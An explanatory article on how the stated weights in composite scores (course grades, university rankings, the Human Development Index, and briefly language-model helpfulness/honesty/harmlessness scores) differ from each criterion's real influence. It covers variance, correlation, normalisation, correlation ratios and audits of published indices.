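# Stated weights and actual influence of criteria in composite scores

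## What the weights in a composite score are taken to mean

A composite score is one number that combines scores on several separate criteria. People who compare countries call it a composite indicator, the term used in the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The best-known example is probably the United Nations' Human Development Index, which up to its 2009 edition averaged measures of life expectancy, education and income per head. University rankings are also composites, as is a course grade when a teacher counts the exam for 50%, coursework for 30% and participation for 20%.

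Developers of language models use the same arithmetic when they score a model's answers on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and want one number to rank or train on. Helpfulness is how well an answer does what the person asking wanted. Honesty is how accurate the answer is and how well it avoids misleading the reader, including about how certain its claims are. Harmlessness is how well the answer avoids injuring the user or anyone else, or helping someone do so.

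Composites are popular because one number is easier to read than twenty. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, cite an inventory of more than 400 country-level indices. Most composites follow the same recipe, a weighted sum:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here y is the composite score of one unit (a country, a student, an answer), x₁ to xₖ are its scores on the k criteria, and w₁ to wₖ are the nominal weights, which the developers state and put into the formula. The weights are normally zero or larger and add up to 1. Under the teacher's scheme, a student with 70 in the exam, 80 in coursework and 90 for participation gets 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 = 77. The weighted sum is by far the most common method, but there are others. The Human Development Index, for example, has multiplied its parts instead of adding them since 2010.

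### Where the weights come from

The weights in a composite score usually don't come from any particular person's judgment. Most composite indicators weight every criterion equally, mostly for practical reasons. Equal weights are easy to explain, and they help developers avoid arguments when the evidence is thin or stakeholders disagree. But equal weights can still favor one topic over another. An index with three health indicators and one education indicator, each weighted 0.25, gives health three quarters of the total weight, whether or not anyone intended it.

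The main alternative is to ask experts. In budget allocation, each expert divides 100 tokens among the criteria, giving more to those he or she thinks matter more. The developers use the average allocations as weights, sometimes after further rounds in which the experts try to reach agreement. The OECD advises against the method for more than ten or twelve criteria, because experts lose track of their own comparisons. It also recommends choosing experts with broad knowledge of the subject. For example, people who know biodiversity as a whole, rather than ornithologists, should weight a biodiversity index.

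*Step 5 Weighting methods*, a set of training slides by Kovacic from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how seventeen experts in three groups set the weights for an index of cultural and creative cities. The groups gave cultural vibrancy 40, 50 and 40 tokens; the creative economy 35, 30 and 40; and the "enabling environment" (education, openness, transport links, governance) 25, 20 and 20. The averages are 43.3, 35 and 21.7. The final weights were 40, 40 and 20, which put the creative economy five points above the experts' average.

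Averages can also hide disagreement. For a poverty index, 42 experts from ten countries divided points among the components, and the Chinese experts differed greatly from the others on ten of them.

The choice of weighting method can change a country's rank. The OECD tried several methods on a United Nations index of technological achievement, using eight indicators and 23 countries. Enrolment in university science courses received a weight of about 0.13 under equal weighting, 0.18 under budget allocation and 0.25 under pairwise comparison, in which experts compare the indicators two at a time and state how many times more important one is than the other. South Korea, which does well on enrolment and on technology exports, came fifth under equal weighting, fourth under budget allocation and second under pairwise comparison. Purely statistical methods derive weights from the correlations in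 the data, but the OECD considers weights "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them.

Readers understandably take a weight as a statement of importance. In budget allocation, an expert divides 100 tokens among the criteria according to their importance, and the resulting numbers go straight into the formula. The weights then appear as percentages that add up to 100, which makes them look like shares. Even specialists describe weights this way. *Tools for Composite Indicators Building*, a European Commission publication, describes a composite indicator as made of individual indicators and weights "that commonly represent the relative importance of each indicator". Becker and colleagues, at the Commission's research centre, say that reading a weight directly as importance may be a misconception, and that this reading seems to underlie both equal weighting and budget allocation.

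An expert who thinks that governments have neglected ozone pollution may put extra tokens on ozone, and the OECD warns that the weight then measures urgency rather than importance. Even if the experts all agreed on each criterion's importance and expressed it perfectly in their weights, its influence on the weighted sum might not match, because that also depends on how the scores are distributed.

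### Variance and correlation

Here is an invented class of five students, with marks out of 100.

| Student | Exam | Coursework | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 64 | 90 |
| B | 50 | 72 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 68 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| E | 90 | 76 | 90 |
| Mean | 60 | 70 | 88 |
| Variance | 400 | 16 | 16 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 4 | 4 |

Variance measures how spread out the scores are. To get it, take each student's distance from the mean, square the distances and average the squares. In the exam the distances are −30, −10, 0, 10 and 30, and the squares 900, 100, 0, 100 and 900 average 400. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which brings the measure back into marks: 20 for the exam, 4 for coursework. (Statisticians who estimate a spread from a sample divide by one less than the number of observations. Here the five students are the whole class.)

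Covariance measures whether two criteria move together. It is calculated by multiplying each student's difference from the mean on one criterion by their difference from the mean on the other, then averaging the products. For exam and coursework the products are 180, −20, 0, 0 and 180, which average 68. This figure is hard to interpret alone because it would change if the teacher marked out of 20. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. Here the correlation is 68 / (20 × 4) = 0.85, so students who do well in the exam tend strongly to do well in coursework. The covariance and correlation between exam and participation are both zero. The correlation between coursework and participation is 0.25.

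Suppose the teacher gives the three columns equal weights of one third and adds up the marks without rescaling them. The exam marks span 60 points, so the exam can separate two students' final grades by up to 20 points. Coursework marks span 12 points and can separate them by at most 4, and participation can separate them by a little over 3. The final grade would mostly reflect the exam, even though the syllabus would list three equal criteria.

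### Putting criteria on a common scale

Developers know that criteria measured in different units can't meaningfully be added, as the OECD warns. They normally rescale each criterion first, usually by one of two methods.

Min-max normalisation sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. With X for the raw score and x for the rescaled one:

x = (X − lowest X) / (highest X − lowest X)

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes min-max scaling as the most common approach, and the European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* recommends it with a scale of 0 to 100. In the class, student B's exam mark becomes (50 − 30) / 60 = 0.33.

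Min-max scaling makes every criterion run from 0 to 1, but it doesn't put them all on an equal footing because their variances can still differ. It divides every score by the criterion's range, so the new variance is the old variance divided by the range squared. For the exam, that is 400 / 60² = 0.11. Coursework also comes out at 16 / 12² = 0.11, but only because its marks happen to be spaced in the same pattern. Participation comes out at 16 / 10² = 0.16, which is almost 50% larger.

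The gap can be far wider in larger groups. For example, a hundred students might be scored on two criteria that both run from 0 to 1. If 99 students score 1 on the first criterion and one scores 0, its variance is about 0.01. If half the students score 0 on the second and half score 1, its variance is 0.25, about 25 times as large.

Standardisation goes after the spread directly. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

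x = (X − mean) / standard deviation

Every criterion then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Student E's exam mark becomes (90 − 60) / 20 = 1.5, so it is 1.5 standard deviations above the class average.

Not everyone standardises, partly because of extreme scores. Student C's participation mark of 80, ten below everyone else's, becomes −2 after standardisation, while Student A's exam mark of 30 out of 100 becomes only −1.5. In a standardised sum with equal weights, participation therefore lowers C's total more than the exam lowers A's. Paruolo and colleagues expect the method to work less well on very skewed data for this sort of reason. They also note that if the mean and standard deviation shift from one year to the next, a country's score can change although the country has not. Min-max scaling with fixed end points avoids that. No rescaling that only shifts and stretches the scores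 can set both the range and the variance, so developers have to choose which drawback to accept.

Neither method touches the correlations. Exam and coursework have a correlation of 0.85 in raw marks, after min-max and after standardisation alike.

### Two meanings of one number

In the formula, the ratio of two weights is the trade-off rate between their criteria. If a unit loses one point on criterion 1, its composite score falls by w₁. Each point gained on criterion 2 adds w₂, so the unit needs w₁/w₂ points there to return to the same score. In a language-model score with weights of 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for honesty and 0.2 for harmlessness, an answer that loses one point of honesty needs 0.6 of a point more helpfulness to make up for it. The *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking of 2008 gave 40% to the opinions of academics and 10% to those of employers, so a university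 needed four points from employers to make up for one lost with academics.

A weighted sum always allows a higher score on one criterion to make up for lower scores on others. In an OECD example, a country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four equally weighted criteria has the same average as a country with 6, 6, 6 and 6.

The weights give the rate at which rescaled points trade off, so the rate in original units also depends on how the marks were rescaled. Under the teacher's published weights of "one third each", a student who drops one participation mark needs six more exam marks to make up for it after min-max normalisation, where a participation mark is worth 1/10 of a rescaled point and an exam mark 1/60. The student needs five after standardisation (1/4 against 1/20) and one on raw marks.

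The other meaning, which readers have in mind, is importance. This is how much a criterion has to do with who scores high and who scores low. A criterion's effective importance is how strongly it actually determines those differences, and it has to be measured from the scores once they have been calculated. Kovacic lists both relative importance and trade-off as meanings of weighting. According to Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, most practitioners hold that only the trade-off reading is correct in a weighted sum, though which meaning developers should aim for is disputed.

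A criterion's trade-off rate and its influence on the ranking differ most visibly when its scores hardly vary. If all five students had 90 for participation, the teacher could raise its weight to 50%, and each participation mark would be worth more exam marks than before, but the exam and coursework would still determine the order of the students. Saltelli and colleagues describe a less extreme case, in which a group of criteria holds half of the total weight but contributes little to the index because its scores barely differ from one unit to the next.

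They add that a small spread can also make the trade-off rate of little use in practice. With equal weights on raw marks, student A, who is 30 marks below the class average in the exam, could in theory make up the gap with 30 extra marks in coursework, but the best coursework mark in the class is only 12 above A's.

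## How variance and correlation change a criterion's influence, and how to measure it

Paruolo and colleagues put numbers on the gap between weight and influence with an invented university dean. She scores her staff on publications, on teaching, and on office hours and administrative work, and she wants the three to count equally. Her composite score is

y = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) / 3

with x₁ for publications, x₂ for teaching and x₃ for administration. To check afterwards how much each criterion counted, she takes its correlation with y and squares it. A squared correlation lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.8 for teaching, a straight line that predicts people's composite scores from their teaching scores accounts for 80% of the variance in the composite.

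### When the variances differ

Suppose the dean's three criteria are uncorrelated and each has a weight of 1/3. Publications have a variance of 7, while teaching and administration each have a variance of 1. Each uncorrelated criterion adds its squared weight times its variance to the variance of the composite, so publications add 1/9 × 7 = 7/9, and teaching and administration add 1/9 each. Because these contributions sum to 1, they are also the criteria's squared correlations with the composite. By this measure, publications have seven times the influence of teaching, although their weights are equal.

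The published figures for teaching and administration are wrong. In both the preprint and the journal article, Paruolo and colleagues give each a squared correlation of 1/63 and an importance relative to publications of 1/49. Their formula gives a squared correlation of 1/9 and a relative importance of 1/7. The covariance of teaching with y is 1/3, which squares to 1/9, and dividing by the variances of teaching and y, both 1, leaves 1/9. Dividing by the variance of publications, which is 7, instead of the variance of teaching gives 1/63. The squared correlations of uncorrelated criteria with their weighted sum must add up to 1, but with 1/63 they add up to 0.81. The error overstates the imbalance but doesn't affect the argument.

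The dean can correct the imbalance by dividing each weight by the criterion's standard deviation and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Publications then get a weight of 0.16 and the other two 0.42 each, and all three squared correlations become one third. Standardising the scores and keeping equal weights has the same effect. Dividing each criterion's scores by the highest possible score does not equalise their spread. For example, administration hours as a fraction of all the hours in a year would hardly vary from one person to the next.

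### When the criteria are correlated

Suppose the dean has standardised the three criteria, so that each has a variance of 1. Publications are uncorrelated with the other two, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, perhaps because the same conscientious people do both well.

With correlated criteria, the variance of the composite has extra terms. Each pair of criteria adds twice the product of their weights and their covariance:

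V(y) = (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.7) / 9 = 4.4 / 9 = 0.49

The covariance of publications with y is 1/3, which comes only from publications' own term in the formula. The covariance of teaching with y is (1 + 0.7)/3, because people with high teaching scores usually have high administration scores too, and both go into y. The squared correlations with y are 1/4.4 = 0.227 for publications and 1.7²/4.4 = 0.657 for teaching and for administration.

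By this measure, teaching is therefore almost three times as important as publications in an index with equal weights and equal variances. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a faculty member who sees these figures and complains that research has become dispensable.

The complaint needs qualifying. The trade-off rate between publications and teaching is still one to one, but how well each criterion predicts the final ranking has changed. Teaching predicts it well partly because it is correlated with administration. The measures of importance differ mainly in how much credit teaching gets for that correlation.

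### The covariance share

Psychometrics, the study of mental tests, met this problem early, because test makers often add up several subtests into a total. Stanley and Wang (1968) and Wang and Stanley (1970) introduced what they called the effective weight of a subtest. It is the criterion's weight times its covariance with the composite, divided by the variance of the composite:

covariance share of criterion i = wᵢ × cov(xᵢ, y) / V(y)

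In *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938), Wilks studied composites that have no outside outcome, such as later job performance, to determine the weights. In *Purely analytic composites*, Beauducel and Kock (2026) credit Wilks, and Dunnette and Hoggatt, who wrote two decades later, with procedures that adjust a composite step by step until standardised criteria contribute about equally to its variance.

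Covariance shares always add up to 1 because the composite is the sum of the weighted criteria, so its variance is the sum of its covariances with each of them. In the dean's index with correlated criteria, the shares are 0.227 for publications and 0.386 each for teaching and administration. Teaching still has a larger share than publications, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.9.

In the class of five students from the first section, equal weights on raw marks give final grades with a variance of 64. The covariance share is 0.81 for the exam, 0.15 for coursework and 0.03 for participation. These shares fit the earlier rough estimate based on the range of the marks.

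A covariance share can also be negative. For example, an invented city index gives economic output a weight of 0.7 and air quality a weight of 0.3. Both are standardised, and the correlation between them is −0.6. The variance of the index is 0.328. The covariance of air quality with the index is 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.12, so its covariance share is 0.3 × (−0.12) / 0.328 = −0.11, and the share of economic output is 1.11. The negative share means that cities with cleaner air tend to score lower on the index, even though air quality has a positive weight.

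Paruolo and colleagues reject the covariance share because they argue that shares that can be negative don't properly divide up the variance. They also object that covariances capture only straight-line relationships, which matters if the aim is to know how well a criterion predicts the composite. But the covariance share describes exactly where the variance of a weighted sum comes from, whatever the shape of the relationships, because it follows from the addition alone. Its negative sign can also be useful, since the squared correlation for air quality (0.04) would show that it matters little but not that it is negatively correlated with the composite.

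COINr's *Weights*, a guide to a software package for building composite scores, gives "effective weight" a different meaning: an indicator's nominal weight multiplied by the weights of the groups that contain it at each higher level of the index. If an indicator makes up a fifth of a pillar, and the pillar makes up a tenth of the index, the indicator's effective weight is 0.02. This number depends only on the formula, not on the scores.

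### The correlation ratio

The measure that Paruolo and colleagues prefer goes back to the statistician Karl Pearson, who in 1905 called it the correlation ratio. It starts from the average composite score of all the units that have the same score on one criterion. Statisticians call this average the conditional mean and write it E(y | xᵢ). As xᵢ changes, the conditional mean traces out a curve. The correlation ratio is the variance of the composite scores along that curve, divided by their total variance:

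Sᵢ = V( E(y | xᵢ) ) / V(y)

In an invented course with 90 students, thirty have an attendance mark of 0, thirty have 5 and thirty have 10. The three groups have average final grades of 65, 50 and 65, perhaps because many of those who never came already knew the subject. The overall average is 60, so the variance of the group averages is (5² + (−10)² + 5²)/3 = 50. If the variance of all 90 final grades is 100, the correlation ratio of attendance is 50/100 = 0.5.

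The squared correlation of attendance with the final grade is 0 because the best straight line through this U-shaped pattern is flat. Attendance still helps predict the grade, but not linearly, so the correlation ratio is high.

The total variance is the variance between the groups plus the average variance within them. In this course, the variance among students with the same attendance mark averages 100 − 50 = 50, half of the original variance. This is the reduction in Paruolo and colleagues' definition of the ratio, "the expected fractional reduction in variance" of the composite if one could fix the criterion. The reduction is "expected" because it can differ between groups, and the ratio averages over them.

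The word "fix" can mislead when criteria are correlated. In the class of five, the squared correlation between coursework and the final grade is 0.84. In a larger class with the same variances and correlations and straight-line relationships, the final grades of students with the same coursework mark would have 84% less variance than those of the whole class. Much of that drop happens because students with the same coursework mark also have similar exam marks. If the teacher instead gave everyone 70 for coursework and left the exam marks unchanged, the variance of the final grades would fall from 64 to 46, a drop of only 28%.

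The correlation ratio compares units that are already alike on a criterion, and it is a poor guide to what happens when someone changes that criterion. Paruolo and colleagues suggest that a country or university could use it to decide where to act first to improve its score. That advice works only if raising one criterion also raises the correlated ones. Otherwise, the gain in the score is the criterion's nominal weight times the number of points added to it, regardless of the correlation ratio.

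When the conditional mean of y given xᵢ is a straight line, the correlation ratio equals the squared correlation. The slope of the line is cov(xᵢ, y)/V(xᵢ), so the variance of the conditional mean is the slope squared times V(xᵢ), or cov(xᵢ, y)²/V(xᵢ). Dividing this by V(y) gives the squared correlation. The dean could use squared correlations because her scores follow a joint normal distribution, in which all conditional means are straight lines.

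It may seem odd that a weighted sum could produce a curve at all. The conditional mean has two parts:

E(y | xᵢ) = wᵢxᵢ + the sum of wₗ E(xₗ | xᵢ) over all the other criteria

The first part is always linear in xᵢ, but the second depends on how the other criteria change with xᵢ, which need not be linear. For example, if education levels rise quickly with income among poor countries and flatten out among rich ones, the plot of an index that includes both against income will curve, even though the index is a weighted sum.

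Anyone who has the published scores can calculate the correlation ratio without changing the index. An earlier way of testing indices was to rebuild the index many times with different weights, ways of filling in missing data and ways of combining the criteria, which requires deciding which alternatives to try.

### Why the ratios don't add up to one

For uncorrelated criteria with straight-line relationships, the correlation ratio is

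Sᵢ = wᵢ²V(xᵢ) / (w₁²V(x₁) + w₂²V(x₂) + … + wₖ²V(xₖ))

and the ratios add up to 1. With correlated criteria they usually don't. In the dean's second case they add up to 0.227 + 0.657 + 0.657 = 1.54, because the variance that teaching and administration share counts once for each of them. If two criteria had a correlation of 1, each would have a ratio of 1 and the sum would be 2. With negative correlations the sum can also fall short. In the city index the ratios are 0.82 for economic output and 0.04 for air quality, which add up to 0.87 before rounding.

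Researchers in sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertain inputs to a mathematical model affect its output, call the correlation ratio the first-order index or main effect. When the inputs depend on each other, each first-order index stays between 0 and 1 but their sum is no longer 1, as *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* (2018) notes. The sum can exceed the total variance, according to *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021). A ratio of 0.66 therefore does not mean that a criterion "makes up 66%" of an index, because the other criteria may well account for 80% of it too.

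A low ratio also doesn't necessarily mean that a criterion can be removed with little effect. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) points out that first-order indices don't contain enough information to decide which inputs a modeller can safely hold constant. In the city index, air quality has a ratio of 0.04, but removing it would change the scores considerably because it offsets part of the effect of economic output.

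Several of these researchers favour Shapley effects, named after a method in game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The method adds the criteria one at a time, measures how much extra variance each explains, and averages the results over all possible orders. In the dean's second case, teaching and administration each explain 0.657 of the variance alone and 0.773 together, so teaching adds only 0.116 if administration comes first. Publications are uncorrelated with both, so they don't affect this calculation. The average of 0.657 and 0.116 is 0.386, the same as teaching's covariance share.

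Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 1, so they are easy to read as percentages. But they mix the influence of the formula with that of correlation. Suppose a composite consists entirely of criterion A, and criterion B has a weight of zero and a correlation of 0.8 with A. B explains 0.64 of the variance if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley effect is the average, 0.32. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists a related limitation, that Shapley effects can't separate dependence between inputs from interactions between them. Interactions don't arise in a weighted sum, but they do when developers multiply the criteria.

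### Estimating the ratio from data

In the attendance example, thirty students shared each mark, so averaging within groups was easy. In most indices, no two countries have exactly the same score on a criterion, so the analyst plots the composite against the criterion, fits a smooth curve through the points, and uses the curve in place of the group averages. Each country's fitted value is the value of the curve at its criterion score. The estimate of Sᵢ is the variance of these fitted values divided by the variance of the actual composite scores.

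The result then depends on the curve. Paruolo and colleagues use local linear kernel regression. To find the height of the curve at a criterion score of, say, 40, it fits a straight line to the data, giving the most weight to units that score close to 40, less to those at 35 or 45, and almost none to those far away. The height of that line at 40 is one point on the curve. The analyst then repeats the calculation at every other score. These weights follow a bell shape whose width is the bandwidth, h.

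With a very large bandwidth, all units count about equally everywhere, and the curve becomes the straight line of linear regression. With a very small one, each point of the curve depends on only one or two units, so the curve passes through nearly every dot on the plot. The fitted values then have almost the same variance as the composite, so the ratio approaches 1, and even a criterion unrelated to the composite can look important.

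The analyst can choose the bandwidth by cross-validation, which means leaving out one unit, fitting the curve to the others, predicting that unit's composite score and squaring the error. After doing this for every unit, the analyst averages the squared errors and picks the bandwidth with the smallest average. Paruolo and colleagues tried a grid of 50 bandwidths for each criterion. When the best was the widest on the grid, they concluded that a straight line would have done as well.

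Their other method was a "plug-in" rule, which roughly estimates how sharply the relationship bends and how noisy the data are, and from these calculates the bandwidth that should give the smallest error. The two methods sometimes gave very different values of h but similar ratios. For the highly cited researchers criterion in the Shanghai university ranking, cross-validation gave a bandwidth of 25.05 and the plug-in rule gave 1.15, with ratios of 0.85 and 0.87. The choice of h is more worrying in small samples. For the pillar on participation and human rights in an index of African governance, which had 53 observations, the estimate ran from 0.43 to 1.00 across the whole grid of bandwidths.

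Paruolo and colleagues also test whether a curve is needed. They compare the squared errors from a straight line with those from the curve, and calculate how often a difference that large would appear by chance if the true relationship were straight. If the test gives no reason to doubt a straight line, the squared correlation is enough to measure the criterion's influence.

Becker and colleagues later replaced the kernel method with Gaussian processes, mainly to get intervals around the estimates. A Gaussian process treats the unknown curve as random. Before seeing any data, the analyst assumes only that the curve takes similar values at nearby scores, and the model's settings control how quickly this similarity fades with distance. The data then make some curves much more probable than others. Becker and colleagues drew 50 samples of the settings from those that fit the data reasonably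 well and calculated the correlation ratio for each. The spread of the 50 ratios shows the uncertainty in the estimate, including uncertainty about how smooth the curve should be.

The method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of units, so ten times as many units take about a thousand times as long, and it gets very slow at around 1,000 units. One of their indices covered 4,789 European drainage basins, so they used penalised splines for it. These join pieces of cubic curves at fixed points called knots. A spline with many knots could follow every bump in the data, so a penalty holds down the coefficients of the extra pieces, and cross-validation sets the size of the penalty. Splines are fast enough for thousands of units, and for procedures that fit hundreds of curves in a row.

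*Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008) had already proposed two estimators of this general kind and applied them to a model of chemical kinetics. For most composite indices, which cover fifty to two hundred countries, sampling error is probably a bigger problem than the choice between a kernel and a spline. An analyst who reports a ratio of 0.63 from 53 countries should give a range with it.

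### Separating a criterion's own influence from its correlations

Coursework in the class of five has a squared correlation of 0.84 with the final grade. If the teacher dropped coursework from the formula and averaged only the exam and participation, coursework's squared correlation with the new grade would still be 0.78. Because the squared correlation barely depends on whether coursework is in the formula, it can't by itself measure how much including coursework affects the grade.

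Becker and colleagues deal with this by splitting the ratio into an uncorrelated part, which comes from the information that only this criterion contains, and a correlated part, which comes from what it shares with the others. They take the idea from earlier work by Xu and Gertner in sensitivity analysis and extend it to curved relationships. For each criterion, the procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate Sᵢ by fitting a curve to the composite against the criterion, as above.
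2. Predict the criterion from all the other criteria with a regression.
3. Subtract the prediction from the criterion's actual scores. The remainders, or residuals, are the part of the criterion that the others can't predict.
4. Fit a curve to the composite against these residuals. The variance of the fitted values divided by the variance of the composite is the uncorrelated part.
5. Subtract the uncorrelated part from Sᵢ to get the correlated part.

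In the dean's second case, the best prediction of the teaching score from administration is 0.7 times the administration score, which leaves residuals with a variance of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. These residuals account for (1/9 × 0.51)/0.49 = 0.116 of the composite's variance, so 0.541 of teaching's 0.657 comes from its correlation with administration. The whole 0.227 for publications is uncorrelated with the other criteria. Counting only the uncorrelated parts, publications have about twice the influence of teaching, the opposite of what the faculty member complained about.

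The results below are for the class of five, with equal weights on raw marks. They use straight lines instead of curves because five students are too few to fit anything else.

| Criterion | Nominal weight | Covariance share | Squared correlation | Uncorrelated part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Coursework | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Participation | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

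Almost all of coursework's influence comes from its correlation with the other criteria. According to Becker and colleagues, the weight of such a criterion may have very little effect on the result, and this is true in the class. With coursework in the formula, the students rank E, D, B, C, A from best to worst. Without it, the only change is that B and C tie.

The table also shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Coursework is nearly as important as the exam by squared correlation, about a fifth as important by covariance share, and almost irrelevant by its uncorrelated part. All three measures are valid. A parent who wants to know whether coursework marks are a good sign of the final grade should look at the squared correlation. A teacher who is considering abolishing coursework should look at the uncorrelated part, and perhaps also compare the rankings with and without coursework.

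The correlated part can be negative. For air quality in the city index, the ratio is 0.04 and the uncorrelated part is 0.18, so the correlated part is −0.13 after rounding. Air quality on its own would have a moderate influence on the index, but cities that do well on it tend to do badly on economic output, and the two effects largely cancel. Becker and colleagues regard a negative correlated part as a sign of a conceptual problem, and mention an index for which the conclusion was to show the criteria side by side instead of adding them up. That seems right for an index whose criteria are all supposed to reflect one underlying quality. If the developers are deliberately weighing competing criteria, they should expect negative correlations and may have good reasons to want a single number anyway.

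The linear regression in the second step removes only straight-line dependence, so any curved relationship between criteria stays in the residuals and is counted in the uncorrelated part. Becker and colleagues therefore repeated the step with a Gaussian process that uses all the other criteria together. In an index of how countries govern their natural resources, the regression and the Gaussian process gave similar results.

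### Comparing measured importance with the weights

To say how far an index departs from its stated weights, Paruolo and colleagues calculate a discrepancy statistic, d_m. They take the criterion with the highest nominal weight as number 1 and express the others relative to it, once by weight and once by correlation ratio:

d_m = the largest value of | wᵢ/w₁ − Sᵢ/S₁ | over all the other criteria

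If several criteria share the highest weight, the one with the largest correlation ratio is criterion 1. A d_m of 0 means that the relative correlation ratios match the relative weights exactly. The dean's index with unequal variances has weight ratios of 1 and a smallest importance ratio of 1/7, so its d_m is 0.86. Her index with correlated criteria has a d_m of 1 − 0.346 = 0.65. The class of five has a d_m of 0.95 because participation's correlation ratio is only 5% of the exam's.

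Since d_m records only the largest gap, two indices with the same d_m can be quite different. One might have a large gap on a single criterion, and the other might have gaps on every criterion. Uncertainty in the ratios also makes d_m uncertain. For the index of African governance, d_m ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 when only the bandwidths changed.

A more basic difficulty is that the two halves of the comparison are on different scales. Correlation ratios are shares of variance, and variance goes with the square of the weight. Take two standardised, uncorrelated criteria with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Nothing distorts the weights here, since the spreads are equal and there is no correlation. The correlation ratios are

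S₁ = (4/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 0.8 and S₂ = (1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 0.2

so weights of 2 to 1 give an importance of 4 to 1. The weight ratio is 0.5, the importance ratio is 0.25, and d_m is 0.25.

For any two uncorrelated standardised criteria, the importance ratio is the square of the weight ratio. If the weight ratio is r, the gap between the two ratios is r − r², which is largest at r = 0.5. Differences in weight alone can therefore produce a d_m of up to 0.25. The 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking had weights of 40, 20, 20, 10, 5 and 5%, so its d_m would have been 0.25 even if all six criteria had been standardised and uncorrelated. Equal weights would produce no such gap, because both ratios would be 1.

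Paruolo and colleagues give the squared relationship in their paper and describe d_m as a pragmatic comparison between a target that is usually a ratio of weights and a result that is a ratio of variances. They also let developers state a different target. If developers don't, the weight ratio becomes the target by default, and a d_m of 0.25 may or may not reflect a real distortion.

Whether the weights are wrong depends on what the developers meant by "twice as important". If they meant that the criterion should account for twice as much variance, weights of 2 to 1 miss the target and d_m should be above zero. If they meant that one standard deviation on the criterion should move the composite twice as far, the weights do what they intended. I doubt that many experts who allocate 100 tokens have either definition in mind.

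The same is true of how Becker and colleagues present their results. They divide each correlation ratio by the sum of all the ratios, so that the results add up to 1, and compare these directly with the weights. For the two criteria above, they would compare ratios of 0.8 and 0.2 with weights of 0.67 and 0.33.

Beauducel and Kock simulated five standardised criteria, giving three a weight of 1 and two a weight of 2. They compared the squares of the weights, so they expected each heavier criterion to share four times as much variance with the composite as each lighter one. An ordinary weighted sum achieved this ratio when the correlations among the criteria were nearly uniform (standard deviation 0.01), but not when they differed more from pair to pair (standard deviation 0.23). Their own method, which adjusts for the correlations, achieved it in every case.

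Developers who want two criteria to contribute to the variance in a ratio of 2 to 1 should, on this account, start from the square roots of the intended shares. The roots of 2 and 1 are 1.41 and 1, which give weights of 0.59 and 0.41 when scaled to sum to 1. If the criteria are standardised and uncorrelated, these weights produce the intended correlation ratios of 0.67 and 0.33. Similarly, d_m would be zero whenever there is no distortion if it compared the importance ratios with the squares of the weight ratios, or the square roots of the importance ratios with the weight ratios.

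COINr measures a criterion's importance by its plain correlation with the index, rather than the square of that correlation. In its example, an index has correlations of 0.94 and 0.84 with its two equally weighted parts. The second part is 89% as important as the first by plain correlations and 80% by squared ones, so the gap from equal importance is 0.11 or 0.20 depending on the measure.

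## What audits of published indices found

Researchers have checked published indices by comparing the correlation ratios in the scores with the stated weights. They didn't run experiments, so the evidence is observational.

Paruolo and colleagues audited six indices: two university rankings, two editions of the Human Development Index, an index of African governance, and the Sustainable Society Index, which scores countries on social and environmental sustainability. Becker and colleagues audited three more. The Resource Governance Index measures transparency and accountability in oil, gas and mining, the Good Country Index measures what countries contribute to the rest of the world, and the Water Retention Index measures how well European landscapes hold back water. In *Changes in the Global Competitiveness Index 4.0 Methodology* (2022), Olczyk, Kuc-Czarnecka and Saltelli audited the index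 that the World Economic Forum uses to compare countries' conditions for productivity.

The table gives the lowest and highest value for each index. The measured shares are correlation ratios rescaled to add up to 1.

| Index | Audit | Units | Correlations between criteria | Stated weights | Measured shares | d_m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | Paruolo and colleagues | 503 universities | 0.48 to 0.87 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.19 | 0.36 |
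| *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, 2008 | Paruolo and colleagues | 400 universities | 0.01 to 0.64 | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Paruolo and colleagues | 142 countries | 0.70 to 0.81 | 0.11 to 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Human Development Index, 2010 | Paruolo and colleagues | 169 countries | not given | 0.33 each | 0.32 to 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance, 2008 | Paruolo and colleagues | 48 or 53 countries | 0.10 to 0.76 | 0.20 each | 0.17 to 0.26 | 0.34 |
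| Sustainable Society Index, 2008 | Paruolo and colleagues | 151 countries | −0.62 to 0.75 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Resource Governance Index, 2013 | Becker and colleagues | 58 countries | 0.41 to 0.82 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Good Country Index | Becker and colleagues | 125 countries | up to 0.78, some negative | 0.14 each | 0.02 to 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Water Retention Index | Becker and colleagues | 4,789 catchments | weak | 0.20 each | 0.10 to 0.31 | 0.69 |
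| Global Competitiveness Index 4.0, 2018 | Olczyk and colleagues | not given | not given | 0.17 to 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.26 | 0.46 |

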